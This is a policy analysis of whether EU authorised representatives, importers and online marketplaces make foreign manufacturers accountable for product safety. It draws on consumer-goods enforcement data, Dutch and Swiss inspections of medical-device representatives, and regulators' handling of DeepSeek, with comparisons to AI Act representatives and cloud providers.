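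A marketplace meets two of the conditions in Kraakman's theory better than a representative does. It can remove a seller's listing, which loses the seller customers, whereas a seller whose representative resigns loses only an address. A large marketplace also earns enough in Europe for a penalty to deter it. It is less well placed to detect a breach, since it may never handle the doll and knows nothing about the softener in the plastic, but it can demand test reports from every seller and remove those who send none.

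*A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* traces the word "gatekeeper" to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used it in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. Lewin's sense of the word fits a marketplace, which decides what reaches the buyer, better than it fits a compliance firm that holds documents.

One weakness is that a marketplace could protect itself by asking every seller for the address of an EU representative and storing the answers without checking anything else. Authorities would then face the same letterbox representatives as before. BEUC's *Towards the European Product Act* (2026) proposes making marketplaces liable even where a representative exists, if that representative "does not take sufficient action". A marketplace would then bear the risk of accepting a useless representative. Legislators and courts would have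 to decide how much action is sufficient.

Some platforms are also outside the EU, so the regulator may face the same difficulty with them as with foreign sellers. The difficulty is smaller with platforms, because a few large ones with millions of European customers are easier to find and threaten than thousands of small sellers. The coalition also includes business groups that want protection from what they regard as unfair competition. Its argument rests on incentives, and its letter gives no example of a country where marketplace liability has reduced unsafe sales. The argument has still gained ground in Brussels, where the Commission's draft law includes liability for marketplaces, as Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported in September.

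BEUC and the coalition would both keep the representative. BEUC points out that the Market Surveillance Regulation requires a responsible business in the EU for only 20 of the 71 product categories that have common EU rules, and wants to extend the duty to all of them. The coalition's 88 associations argue that without such a business, EU requirements become optional in practice for overseas sellers. They consider the representative useful when someone with more to lose has a reason to check it.

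AI has no exact equivalent of the online marketplace, but app stores control access to many chatbot apps, and cloud companies rent out the computers on which developers train and run models. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises two proposals that would give cloud companies a similar role. Egan and Heim argue that the US government should require these companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must verify theirs. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could also keep records, check compliance and enforce rules. *Beyond Training* finds that the same reasoning applies to companies that host finished models for users, but that nobody has yet worked out how this would operate in practice.

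These proposals are limited because a developer that owns its computers and offers a chatbot on its own website needs neither a cloud company nor an app store. Europe would then have to find another business to hold responsible, such as an internet provider. The case for regulating businesses that control access is strongest where the developer cannot easily do without them.

### Bargaining power over the developer

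Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, and the researcher Pankaj Raj studied how regulators around the world dealt with DeepSeek in the year after its chatbot became popular. Their two conclusions about representatives are in tension.

Christakis and Raj call the GDPR's representative requirement "a powerful enforcement lever". When Greece ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative, the company did so within a week, while broader investigations into its use of personal data dragged on. They attribute this to the simplicity of the demand, since a company either has a representative or does not, and the remedy is equally clear. They also think the appointment matters in itself, because without a reachable, accountable entity in the territory, legal rights and supervisory powers may remain largely theoretical.

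Christakis and Raj argue, however, that enforcement across borders "faces structural limits when the target does not prioritize market access". DeepSeek at first denied that EU law applied to it, and Italy's ban on the service was still in force a year later. In South Korea, by contrast, the company cooperated, and its app was back in the app stores within about ten weeks. European law relies on the assumption that access to a rich market is valuable enough to make foreign companies comply, and Christakis and Raj conclude from DeepSeek's first year that this assumption is weak.

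Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the difference. The Korean regulator had imposed severe penalties before, including ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea also requires foreign companies that already have a business unit in the country to use it as their representative, while the GDPR lets them hire an outside firm. Finally, DeepSeek may have wanted the Korean market more than any single European one, and they consider this perhaps the most important factor.

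The explanation about local business units is the weakest of the three. Its proponents themselves say that South Korea strengthened that rule in April 2025. DeepSeek had named a Korean representative by late February and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training in March, so the stronger rule can hardly have caused its early cooperation. The rule may still be a good one, because a business unit has staff and property that a hired firm lacks, but DeepSeek's case is poor evidence for it. The other two explanations are plausible but hard to separate, since one company's behaviour towards two sets of regulators is not enough to tell whether fear of penalties or desire for the market mattered more.

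A stricter version of this view would be that only bargaining power counts. Suppose a developer earns a profit of €3 million a year in the EU, has no property there and would have to spend €5 million a year to comply. It loses less by ignoring the regulator, even if the regulator can shut it out of the market. If its yearly EU profit is instead €300 million and it has a Dublin subsidiary with a large bank account, it will probably comply. Hiring a compliance firm in Tallinn as its representative changes neither calculation, because the firm adds nothing to what the developer could lose. Appointing the Dublin subsidiary gives the regulator a convenient address, but the regulator could already reach the subsidiary's money.

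Christakis and Raj do not go that far. They allow that some of DeepSeek's failures may have come from inexperience and overload. The company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it launched its R1 model in January 2025, and it admitted to the Korean regulator that it had not taken Korean legal requirements into account when launching worldwide. A company like that may be willing to comply but not know how. A competent representative could tell it what the law requires before a dispute begins, a benefit that a calculation of profits and penalties leaves out.

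### Where the views part

The most basic dispute is whether anyone at the representative's address has the documents and can answer questions about them. If nobody is there, the developer cannot even be reached, let alone held accountable. IGJ found empty offices but still regards representatives as firms that it can correct. BEUC, which looks at consumer goods, sees a role that exists mainly in theory. Both could be right about their own sector, because an inspectorate that visits representatives will eventually find the empty offices, while an authority that only writes letters may not.

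People also disagree about whether liability makes a representative check its client's work. One test is to compare representatives for medical devices, who share liability with the manufacturer, with those for toys or chairs, who generally do not. If the medical device representatives are no more thorough, then either liability is too unlikely to motivate them or they are unable to do the checking. The comparison is imperfect because medical devices also face stricter rules in other respects.

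A representative that takes its duties seriously may still be unable to pay for the harm its client causes. Scholars of corporate fraud faced this problem two decades ago. John Coffee proposed a form of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) that would make gatekeepers insurers of their clients' conduct. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, compares this with his own earlier proposal. Coffee would cap a gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client, whereas Partnoy would make it liable for a percentage of the damages. Coffee argued that his version was less likely to bankrupt gatekeepers.

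If liability were capped at ten times the annual fee, a representative that receives €20,000 a year from a developer would owe at most €200,000. That is a large sum for a small firm but would do little to compensate the victims of a large accident. If the representative were instead liable for 5% of damages, a €100 million award would leave the same firm owing €5 million, more than twelve times its annual turnover of €400,000. The firm would need insurance, and an insurer would want to know much more about the developer's safety work than the representative usually knows.

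Whether developers respond is harder to judge than the Greek order suggests. DeepSeek's quick appointment of a representative fits the view that the duty gives authorities strong leverage. It fits equally well with BEUC's suspicion that representatives exist mainly on paper, since a company may comply quickly because appointing one costs almost nothing. Better evidence would be how a developer responds when an authority later asks for something expensive, such as changing how it trains a model or withdrawing a service.

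Finally, the views differ on whether anyone can withhold an AI model from the market. An importer can keep dolls in its warehouse, and a marketplace can delete their listing. A chatbot that runs on the developer's servers stays available until the developer, or a company it depends on, cuts off European users. People who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep running them on their own computers. A developer that publishes weights for free and sells nothing in Europe has no listing for a marketplace to delete and no European revenue for a regulator to threaten.

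## Do named representatives exist, and are products safer for it? Consumer goods

Authorities have been checking boxes and websites for responsible operators since July 2021, so consumer goods are a good place to test BEUC's complaint that representatives do not work in practice. The fullest account is the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the implementation of Article 4* (2025), which the Market Surveillance Regulation required. Most of its figures combine all four kinds of responsible operator (EU manufacturers, importers, representatives and fulfilment warehouses), so they are evidence about the system as a whole and only partly about representatives.

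### Who answered the survey

The consultancy Deloitte gathered most of the data for the Commission between August 2023 and July 2024. Of roughly 1,000 market surveillance authorities in the EU, 118 answered its survey. Ten of them had never checked a product covered by Article 4, so most of the percentages are based on the other 108. Germany supplied 25 of the 118 responses and Spain 11, while France, Poland and Belgium supplied one each.

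Businesses were much harder to reach. Deloitte heard from 60 manufacturers, two importers, one fulfilment service provider and no authorised representatives. Fifty of the manufacturers took part only because Deloitte hired the polling company Ipsos to find respondents in Germany and France. A manufacturer in Germany is its own responsible operator, so it doesn't need to appoint one. The survey therefore contains almost nothing from the foreign sellers whose behaviour Article 4 was meant to change, and nothing from authorised representatives about how many clients they take on, what they charge or how often they ask to see a test report.

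Most of the concrete data come from 2022, the rule's first full year. The Commission acknowledges these limits and does not call its review a full evaluation.

### One failure in eight, or six in seven

The authorities in the survey reported 29,745 checks for 2022. In 7% of them, the product had no named responsible operator. In another 5%, it had one, but the authority could not reach the business or the business denied having the role.

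Results were far worse when authorities from 11 countries examined 215 online offers from sellers outside the Union between July and December 2023. They wrote to each seller, usually the manufacturer, to ask who its responsible operator was, and about 92 (43%) named one. The authorities then wrote to the named businesses, and only 34% confirmed the role. That left 31 of the 215 offers (14%) compliant.

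| | Checks reported for 2022 | Joint action, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 29,745 checks across all sales channels | 215 online offers from outside the EU |
| Usual method | Look for the operator's name on the product | Write to the seller, then to the business it names |
| No operator named | 7% (about 2,080) | 57% (about 123) |
| Operator named but wrong or unconfirmed | 5% (about 1,490) | 28% (about 61) |
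| Passed | 88% (about 26,180) | 14% (31) |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Even if the 215 offers were a random sample, the margin of error would only run from about 10% to 19%.

The failure rates differ partly because the two exercises checked different goods. The 2022 checks included products on shop shelves, which usually have an importer or an EU manufacturer behind them, while the joint action left these out. If 86% of direct online offers from abroad fail, as they did in the joint action, then an overall failure rate of 12% means that such offers made up at most 14% of the 2022 checks (0.12 divided by 0.86), even if everything else passed. Yet e-commerce accounts for 97% of customs declarations for imports, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. A declaration may cover a whole container or a single doll, so the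 share of declarations is not directly comparable with the share of checks. Still, if the joint action is roughly typical, ordinary inspections largely miss the trade that Article 4 was written for.

The authorities also checked more thoroughly in 2023. Inspectors discover a false address by writing to it, so those who only read the label will accept it. About 5% of the names found on products in 2022 proved wrong, compared with 66% that proved wrong or went unconfirmed in the joint action. The Commission does not report how many of the 29,745 checks included a letter or a telephone call, so the 2022 figure is best read as a minimum.

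The joint action probably understates compliance, since it counted a failure to reply as non-compliance. A seller that ignored an authority's letter may still have put a proper operator's name on the box, and a real representative may have overlooked its mail. But even if every business that the sellers named was genuine, only 43% of the offers would have complied. The authorities also selected the offers themselves, and these covered only 37% of the product sectors under Article 4. The 14% may therefore not hold for all foreign goods, but it is a better guide than the 88% for parcels posted directly to buyers.

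### Replies from the operators that exist

Operators usually reply and cooperate when authorities can find them. In the survey, 72% of authorities said responsible operators replied always or in most cases when contacted about a suspect product. Operators that replied met the deadline in 75% of cases and cooperated in 73%.

However, an authority can write only to an operator it has found. A prompt reply from the Lyon wholesaler counts toward the 72%, but a seller with no address in Europe is left out of the calculation. Several authorities told Deloitte that operators, especially fulfilment warehouses, are very difficult to identify when the product does not name them. Extra searching usually fails to identify them.

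It is also unclear how many of these replies are due to Article 4, because importers and EU manufacturers could answer letters before 2021 too. When authorities were asked whether cooperation had improved under the rule, 47% could not tell, 28% saw no improvement, 21% saw a slight improvement and 4% saw a significant one. Nearly half of the authorities that had a view therefore noticed some improvement. This is among the most favourable results in the review, but it concerns whether authorities can reach someone about a product, not whether products are safer.

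The survey also covered which kind of operator makes compliance with Article 4 particularly challenging. Importers were named most often (37%), followed by fulfilment service providers (35%), representatives (17%) and manufacturers (11%). This gives some reason to doubt that importers are a more reliable alternative to letterbox representatives. But Deloitte did not establish how often authorities deal with each kind of operator, and importers may rank first because there are more of them.

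### Whether products improved

A responsible operator might make products safer by getting faulty ones corrected. Foreign manufacturers might also stop sending faulty products if they could be traced. The Commission looked for this deterrent effect and found no sign of it. Authorities found breaches of product rules in 12% of their checks on covered products in both 2019, two years before Article 4 applied, and 2022. Across all the products they checked, the rate fell from 11% to 9%, which, taken at face value, means that only products outside Article 4 improved.

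I put little weight on that contrast, and critics of representatives should do the same. Authorities choose to check products they already suspect, so the percentage depends on their choices as well as on the goods. An inspectorate that gets better at spotting bad chargers will report more breaches even if chargers are improving. Legislators also chose the laws that Article 4 covers partly because breaches were common there. Without the rule, the covered products might have become worse as online trade grew.

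Half of the authorities (54 of 108) saw no change in the compliance and safety of covered products compared with others, 40 had no opinion, and only 14 noticed a change in either direction. For covered goods sold online, 6% of authorities thought breaches had become less frequent since 2021, and about 10% thought they had become more frequent.

The rule costs very little. Almost two thirds of authorities saw no change in their costs, and the Commission considers the cost to law-abiding businesses marginal. Even a modest improvement in safety would therefore justify the rule, but an improvement that small would be hard to detect with a survey like Deloitte's.

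### Why customs could not enforce the rule

Customs officers are well placed to stop parcels that have no responsible operator, since they can act before the goods reach the buyer. They normally use the data in customs declarations to choose which consignments to inspect, but the declarations did not include the operator's name and officers could not look it up elsewhere. They could identify parcels without an operator only by opening them and reading the label. The Commission concludes that this "basically prevents any effective enforcement at EU external borders", which had been a core aim of Article 4.

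Seven of the ten customs authorities in the survey said they checked for an operator, apparently in most cases while inspecting goods for other reasons. Four of the ten saw no change in the number of non-compliant products at the border, two saw an increase, and four did not know.

Inspections are also rare. Ashton gives 203 customs checks on product compliance per million imports in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024, when about one import in 12,000 was checked. The rate fell because low-value consignments grew from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion over the same two years. If all imports grew at that pace, the number of checks actually rose by about a third. According to the European Commission's *A comprehensive EU toolbox for safe and sustainable e-commerce* (2025), authorities in six countries had to supervise 89% of directly imported online purchases in 2024.

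Suppose a seller posts 100,000 dolls worth €5 each, in separate parcels, without appointing a representative. At 82 checks per million, customs will open about eight parcels. If officers confiscate all eight, the seller loses about €41, which is probably less than any representative would charge for a year's work.

A customs reform that the Commission proposed in 2023 would add the operator's name to the data that officers receive. Without that information, nobody could systematically enforce the rule at the border, so the results since 2021 are weak evidence of how it would work if it were enforced there.

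### Names on listings, real and borrowed

Online offers now have to display the responsible person's details, so authorities can check for them without opening a parcel. National authorities cooperating through the Consumer Safety Network did this in a coordinated sweep from 1 April to 15 May 2025. They checked 1,741 offers of childcare articles, such as baby carriers and walkers, on 47 online marketplaces. The network's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* reports that 68% of the offers gave full details, 4% gave partial details, and 28% gave none.

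On the five largest platforms in the sweep (AliExpress, Amazon, Shein, Temu and Zalando), 81% of offers gave full details, compared with 38% on smaller platforms. A large platform can presumably require every seller to provide these details before a listing goes live, but sellers can still enter false ones.

National authorities found that some sellers had named responsible persons that did not exist, or real businesses that did not know they had been named. This is easy to do because shoppers see only the name, not the written mandate that is supposed to support it. The authorities did not publish a count of such cases, and the sweep mainly checked whether the details were on the page. True compliance would have been about 23% if only 34% of the displayed names were genuine, as in the joint action of 2023, and about 64% if about 95% were genuine, as in the checks reported for 2022. The rule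 mostly fails on the first estimate and mostly works on the second, and authorities could find out which is closer by writing to the named businesses.

More offers gave full details of the responsible person (1,182) than of the manufacturer (912), so at least 270 offers gave a complete EU contact without fully identifying the manufacturer. Such a contact gives an inspector some help, provided the contact knows who made the product.

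Authorities repeated the exercise in 2026, from May to July according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană* (2026). They checked nearly 1,700 offers of childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that 58% of the offers identified the product, the manufacturer and the responsible person. The 2025 figure of 68% covered only the responsible person, so the two are not directly comparable. Only 52% of offers gave full manufacturer details in 2025, so at most 52% can have met all three requirements that year. If the authorities applied the same standard, the 2026 result is at least six percentage points better, though part of the gain may come from the different mix of products and marketplaces.

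When the details were missing or the product was dangerous, authorities mostly turned to the marketplace. They sent marketplaces 252 orders in the 2025 sweep and 560 in the 2026 one. Marketplaces had responded to 79% of the 2025 orders by the time the network wrote its summary. The CCPC, Ireland's consumer protection authority, sent 72 of those orders, and the platforms removed all 72 listings. Across the EU, authorities saw ten products or listings reappear after removal.

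### Test purchases and alerts

A genuine address doesn't guarantee that a doll is safe, so authorities also buy and test products. They often do this under a false identity so that the seller can't send an inspector a better specimen than its customers get. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on product safety* calls this "mystery shopping".

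Customs and market surveillance authorities checked toys and small electronic devices from four major online marketplaces between April and June 2025. Ashton reports that 55% broke EU rules and that laboratory testing found 84% dangerous. The 84% is presumably a share of the smaller group that inspectors sent to the laboratory, since a dangerous product also breaks the rules. The authorities chose these categories because they expected problems, so neither percentage applies to everything sold on the four sites.

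French inspectors found that 75% of the products they checked from foreign marketplaces breached EU rules, according to the trade publication Retail Insight Network. Their work led to the withdrawal of more than 100,000 units from sale, including 57,000 toys. The platforms had to remove the offers and inform affected buyers. The enforcement had visible effects, but it relied on the platforms, and the number of units withdrawn does not measure how many dangerous toys buyers returned.

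Products bought in shops do better than those bought online, though not well. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules* describes a European test of 89 toys in which 10 of 27 from physical shops passed (37%), compared with 5 of 62 bought online (8%). In a similar exercise in 2020, before Article 4 applied, 26 of 43 activity toys from shops passed, as did 9 of 18 bought online. The gap fits the argument that importers have more reason to check products because they have money tied up in stock, but it fits equally well with the explanation that shops sell more expensive toys from better-known brands. Because the 2020 group included only 18 online toys, the apparent fall in the online pass rate from half to 8% may also be due in good part to which toys the inspectors happened to buy.

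The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports 4,671 alerts in 2025 on Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. That was a record and 13% more than in 2024. Authorities' follow-up measures, such as recalls and removals of listings, rose by 35%. These numbers are a poor guide to whether goods have become more dangerous, because alerts also depend on how much authorities inspect. If governments doubled the number of inspectors, alerts would probably rise while shoppers became safer.

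Cosmetics accounted for 36% of the alerts and were the most frequently reported category for the third year running. They already needed a responsible person in the Union before Article 4 existed, so a long-standing duty to name somebody has not kept dangerous cosmetics off the market. The duty may still have reduced their number, and one newly banned ingredient can put many creams and perfumes in breach at once. About 35% of the alerts (1,648) concerned products from within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), so manufacturers within easy reach of inspectors can make dangerous products too.

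Dangerous products also stay on sale after authorities have identified them. The European Commission (2026) describes a program that searches the web for products already listed in Safety Gate. In 2025 it scanned more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 such products.

The European Commission has acted directly against the largest platforms. Soares (2026) reports in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* that it fined Temu €200 million in 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. In November it followed up with *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, which criticises Temu's checks on product compliance, moderation of listings and penalties for sellers. Temu can contest this provisional finding. Both actions rest on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and target the marketplace rather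 than its sellers or their representatives.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study compares similar products with and without a genuine representative. The 2023 joint action established which operators were real but did not test the products. The 2025 test purchases measured safety, but the published results do not separate goods with a confirmed operator from goods with a false one or none. The survey relied on authorities' memories and impressions. The evidence is therefore much stronger on whether operators exist than on whether they make products safer.

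The Commission suggests that a missing operator may be a warning sign, because a manufacturer that ignores a simple labelling rule may also ignore the safety rules. That is plausible, and it would help inspectors decide which parcels to open, but it would not show that appointing a representative makes a product safer. A careful doll manufacturer is likely both to use safe plastic and to hire a representative, and its dolls would be just as safe without the representative.

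Authorities could run a better test. They could buy several hundred toys of the same type and price from foreign sellers, write to each named operator to check that it is real, and send all the toys to the same laboratory. If 55% of toys without a genuine operator and 45% of those with one were unsafe, about 390 toys in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. To learn whether the representative caused the difference, authorities would need a change that the sellers did not choose. One such change came in December 2024, when the duty was extended to furniture and other ordinary consumer goods. Authorities could have compared chairs before and after that date with toys, which the duty already covered. That would have required random test purchases in 2024, and the published checks from that period are not random.

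The Commission must complete a full evaluation of the Market Surveillance Regulation, including Article 4, by 31 December 2026. Ashton points out that it scheduled its proposal for a replacement law for the third quarter of that year, before the evaluation was due in the fourth.

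## Does liability make representatives and importers check? Medical devices

A patient injured by a foreign pacemaker or syringe may be able to sue the manufacturer's EU representative for the full damage. Representatives for toys and chairs have generally not faced this risk. Dutch and Swiss inspectors have visited device representatives and gone through their files. These visits provide some evidence of what representatives do with the documents they hold, while the consumer goods surveys mostly covered whether a responsible operator exists.

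### Articles 11, 13 and 15

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), has applied since May 2021. A separate regulation with nearly the same rules on representatives has applied since May 2022 to tests on blood and other samples from the body.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer outside the Union must appoint a "sole" representative for each group of devices with a similar purpose or technology. The Seoul manufacturer of insulin pumps could appoint one firm for its pumps and another for its thermometers, but could not split the pumps between two firms. An inspector who hears that a pump is overdosing patients therefore has only one representative to contact.

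The representative's minimum tasks resemble those in Article 22 of the AI Act, but it must keep documents on implants for 15 years instead of 10. It must also immediately forward complaints about suspected incidents to the manufacturer. If the authority in its own country requests a sample device, the representative must forward the request to the manufacturer and check that the authority receives the sample.

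As under the AI Act, the representative must end the mandate and tell the authority why if the manufacturer breaks the rules. But Article 12 of the medical device rules also regulates the handover to a new representative. The manufacturer, the new representative and, where practicable, the old one must agree in writing on the date of the change, the transfer of documents and the old representative's continuing duty to forward complaints.

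Resigning is still a drastic step. According to the *Guidance on Authorised Representatives* (2022) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the national authorities sit, a representative can end its mandate only for a whole device group. A representative that objects to one pump must give up all the client's pumps, unless the manufacturer takes that pump off the market. MDCG also calls termination a "right" of the representative, although Article 11 lists it among the tasks that the mandate must require. A representative that wants to keep its client could rely on the guidance to argue that termination is optional, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

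Article 15 requires every representative to have a compliance officer permanently at its disposal. The officer needs four years' experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or one year's experience and a relevant degree. According to MDCG, the manufacturer's own compliance officer cannot also serve as the representative's, so a second person has to look at the file. Article 15 also protects the manufacturer's officer from retaliation for doing the work properly, but its wording does not extend that protection to the representative's officer.

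Article 13 gives importers much the same duties as Article 23 of the AI Act, including checking that the manufacturer has appointed a representative and adding their own name and address. A Rotterdam wholesaler of the pumps must also check that each one is in the EU device database and has a unique device identifier, the code that lets authorities trace it. The wholesaler must store the pumps properly and keep a register of complaints and recalls.

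### When a representative has to pay

Article 11(5) makes the representative jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer for defective devices, so a victim can claim the whole sum from either. Suppose a pump made by a company in Seoul injures a patient in Utrecht, and a court sets the damage at €200,000. The patient could claim all of it from the local representative without first pursuing the manufacturer.

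As MDCG reads Article 11(5), the representative is liable only if two conditions are met. The manufacturer must be liable for the defective pump under ordinary product liability law, which does not require proof of negligence. The manufacturer must also have breached its duties under Article 10, including those on design, risk management, clinical evidence, quality control and labelling. On that reading, if the manufacturer complied with Article 10 and the pump was defective anyway, the representative owes nothing under Article 11(5). The patient's lawyer could answer that a defective pump nearly always breaches Article 10, because Article 10(1) requires manufacturers to design and make devices in accordance with the Regulation's safety requirements.

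MDCG leaves the courts to decide whether the manufacturer's breach must have caused the injury for the representative to be liable. Suppose the manufacturer never translated the instructions into Dutch, but the pump failed because of a bad valve. The missing translation alone could make the representative liable for the injury only if the law does not require a causal link.

A representative's duty to check is much narrower than its possible liability. MDCG interprets "verify" as checking that the technical documentation exists. A firm can confirm that the file contains a risk analysis without reading it, and still become liable because the analysis was worthless. Liability is supposed to give the firm a reason to read it. MDCG therefore says that representatives may have "a particular interest" in verifying that the manufacturer has met its obligations, including the duty to have enough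 financial cover for claims.

That last example suggests that a representative can protect itself more easily by asking for the manufacturer's insurance certificate than by studying the pump. The insurance helps patients if something goes wrong, but it doesn't make the pump safer unless the insurer examines the pump.

Even a representative that takes the risk seriously may find thorough checks too expensive. If a yearly review of the pump's file costs €5,000 and lowers the chance of a €1 million claim from 0.4% to 0.2%, it saves an average of €2,000 in claims, so the firm loses €3,000 by doing it. If the possible claim is €5 million, the average saving rises to €10,000 and the review pays for itself, provided that the firm has €5 million to lose.

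The Regulation's preamble, which MDCG quotes, treats the representative as liable together with the importer and the manufacturer, although Article 11(5) does not name importers.

### What the older directives lacked

The directives that preceded the Regulation already required foreign manufacturers to have a representative, but did not require the representative to share their liability or have a qualified compliance officer. Manufacturers may still sell many "legacy" devices, certified under the directives, until the end of 2027 or 2028. For these devices, MDCG says the directives' requirements for representatives continue to apply, along with parts of the new Regulation. The parts it lists include the duties to supply information and forward complaints, but not the duties to verify the documents or end the mandate when the manufacturer breaks the law.

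A television programme helped prompt the reform by claiming that faulty surgical instruments were reaching the United Kingdom. SRA's *Defective surgical instruments*, a trade press report, says the claims highlighted the need for greater clarity about what a representative was supposed to do. The best-known scandal of the period, however, did not involve a representative, because Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone, was a French manufacturer within reach of French inspectors. The reform covered much more than representatives, tightening control of the private bodies that certify devices and raising the standards of clinical evidence.

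### Twenty-four visits in the Netherlands

IGJ, the Dutch health inspectorate, counted 170 device representatives in the Netherlands in 2019 and 347 in 2022. It attributes the growth partly to the pandemic, which created a sudden need for devices from abroad, and partly to Brexit, which meant that British manufacturers needed a representative in the Union and representatives based in Britain had to move. The two totals come from partly different databases, so some of the increase may reflect differences in record-keeping. Still, the introduction of joint liability in 2021 did not visibly deter firms from acting as representatives. Most of the growth came from those representing at most two manufacturers, whose number rose from 126 to 293.

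Of the 347 representatives, 54 had three or more foreign manufacturers as clients, and IGJ inspected 24 of these between November 2022 and September 2023. It did not inspect the 293 with fewer clients, so the results may not hold for a firm with one client or a subsidiary that represents only its parent manufacturer.

The firms knew the inspection criteria in advance, because IGJ had published them in its *Toetsingskader Gemachtigden* (2023). The criteria cover the mandate, the compliance officer's qualifications and the tasks in Article 11. The document describes the number of points as small and excludes anything a firm does as an importer or distributor. Even so, 9 of the 24 representatives (38%) breached at least one basic requirement, and some breached several. If the inspectorate had drawn the 24 at random from the 54, the true share among larger firms would probably be between a quarter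 and a half.

On paper, most of the rest looked respectable:

| What inspectors looked for | Representatives that had it |
|---|---|
| A compliance officer with the required qualifications | 24 of 24 |
| Documentation, declaration and any certificate for the devices requested | 22 of 24 |
| No breach of the basic requirements | 15 of 24 |

Every mandate the inspectors read also left the manufacturer's duties with the manufacturer. The paperwork problems included missing copies of mandates, signatures from people who could not show they had authority to sign, and mandates that did not specify which devices they covered.

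More seriously, IGJ found empty offices at several addresses. In most of these cases, the representative had its main place of business outside the EU and did most of its work there. A Dutch inspector who went to such an address to ask about an insulin pump would find nobody to question and would still have to write abroad for answers.

Inspectors found unverified documents, compliance officers with too little practical knowledge, and officers who could not act independently enough of their director. In one-person firms, that person was also the compliance officer, and there was often no plan for what would happen if they fell ill.

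IGJ reports these observations as its general picture and lists the breaches at the nine firms separately. A representative could therefore pass the basic inspection and still do very little. The 38% figure measures legal breaches. IGJ gives no count of firms that checked in name only, which would be better evidence of whether liability works.

Careful checking is even harder for a representative with many devices or clients. One with 50,000 devices would need about 30 full-time employees just to spend one hour a year on each. The representative with the most clients in the Netherlands acts for 1,400 manufacturers, according to IGJ, and would need six or seven employees to give each client one day a year. Article 11 does not limit how many devices one firm may take on. The inspectors examined at least three mandates at each representative, which could be a very small sample for a firm with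 1,400 clients.

A few firms had found workable methods. Three used software that let an importer begin its own checks only after the representative had verified the manufacturer's documents. The sale therefore had to wait for the representative's approval, whereas a representative who resigned months later could not have delayed it.

### Swiss representatives and importers

Switzerland has copied much of the EU's device law but is outside the EU's market surveillance system. A foreign manufacturer therefore needs a separate Swiss representative, who is jointly liable with it. Between March and May 2022, Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, inspected a random sample of 20 registered representatives and found failings at 14 of them (Swissmedic, 2022). The failings mainly concerned the contents of contracts with manufacturers and the responsibility for reporting serious incidents.

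The Swiss rate of 70 per cent is nearly double the Dutch rate, but the two are not directly comparable. The inspectors used different checklists, and Swiss representatives have extensive duties to report incidents on the manufacturer's behalf. The Swiss visits also came earlier, when the rules were newer. Swissmedic found that most representatives knew the rules well and applied them satisfactorily, and it expected them to fix most of the problems by amending contracts. A contract that does not say who reports a death to the regulator is a real defect, but it is much easier to fix than an unstaffed office.

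Half of the Swiss representatives were subsidiaries of the manufacturer, 35% were service firms, and 15% were also importers. Swissmedic published only combined figures, so the results can't be compared by type. A comparison would show how much access to the engineers' files matters, because a subsidiary can usually get them, while a service firm has only what its client sends.

Importers did not do well either. Between March and November 2025 Swissmedic inspected 30 companies that import everyday hospital supplies, such as catheters, cannulas and surgical instruments. The visits were announced in advance, and Swissmedic (2026) found deficiencies at 17 of the 30:

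| Deficiency | Importers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete verification of devices | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Missing or incomplete importer details | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Inadequate storage or transport | 4 of 30 (13%) |

Some importers had more than one deficiency. Nearly half of the companies hadn't verified their devices completely, which counts against the argument that a business with money tied up in stock will check what it buys. Perhaps importers trust manufacturers they have dealt with for years. They may also expect, often correctly, that an incomplete check will never have consequences for them.

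Swissmedic also reviewed 232 devices at these importers and found deficiencies in 51 (22%). Deficiencies include incomplete importer details, so they don't necessarily mean that a device was dangerous. The rate was 26% for the 133 legacy devices and 17% for the 99 devices under the new rules. This is the most direct hint in either country that stricter rules improve compliance, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The two groups also differ in age and paperwork.

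Swissmedic saw "only minor improvements" compared with a similar campaign in 2023, which its *Focus campaigns* says also covered 30 importers. With samples this small, the share of importers with deficiencies would have had to fall by roughly 25 percentage points before anyone could be fairly confident that the change was real. The comparison therefore can't measure modest progress, but it largely rules out a dramatic improvement after the first round of inspections.

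### What inspectors gained from having someone to visit

The visits themselves support a favourable reading of this record, because inspectors saw the documentation they asked for at 22 of the 24 Dutch businesses. That is more than an authority could expect when looking for the maker of an unlabelled doll.

The inspections also led some of the nine Dutch representatives to correct their faults immediately, and IGJ took no further action against them. It warned or fined the rest but has not published how many it fined or how large the fines were, so it is unclear whether the penalties would worry a firm with hundreds of clients. IGJ announced that it would intensify its supervision in 2024 and look beyond the basic requirements, to areas where there are doubts about whether representatives really check.

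Representatives also let a regulator reach many manufacturers. In June 2023 Swissmedic wrote to every registered Swiss representative, asking them to check their mandates for devices with certificates from ECM, a German company formerly authorised to certify devices. In January 2024 it announced a targeted follow-up check of representatives. Without representatives, Swissmedic would first have had to work out which manufacturers had used ECM and sold to Switzerland.

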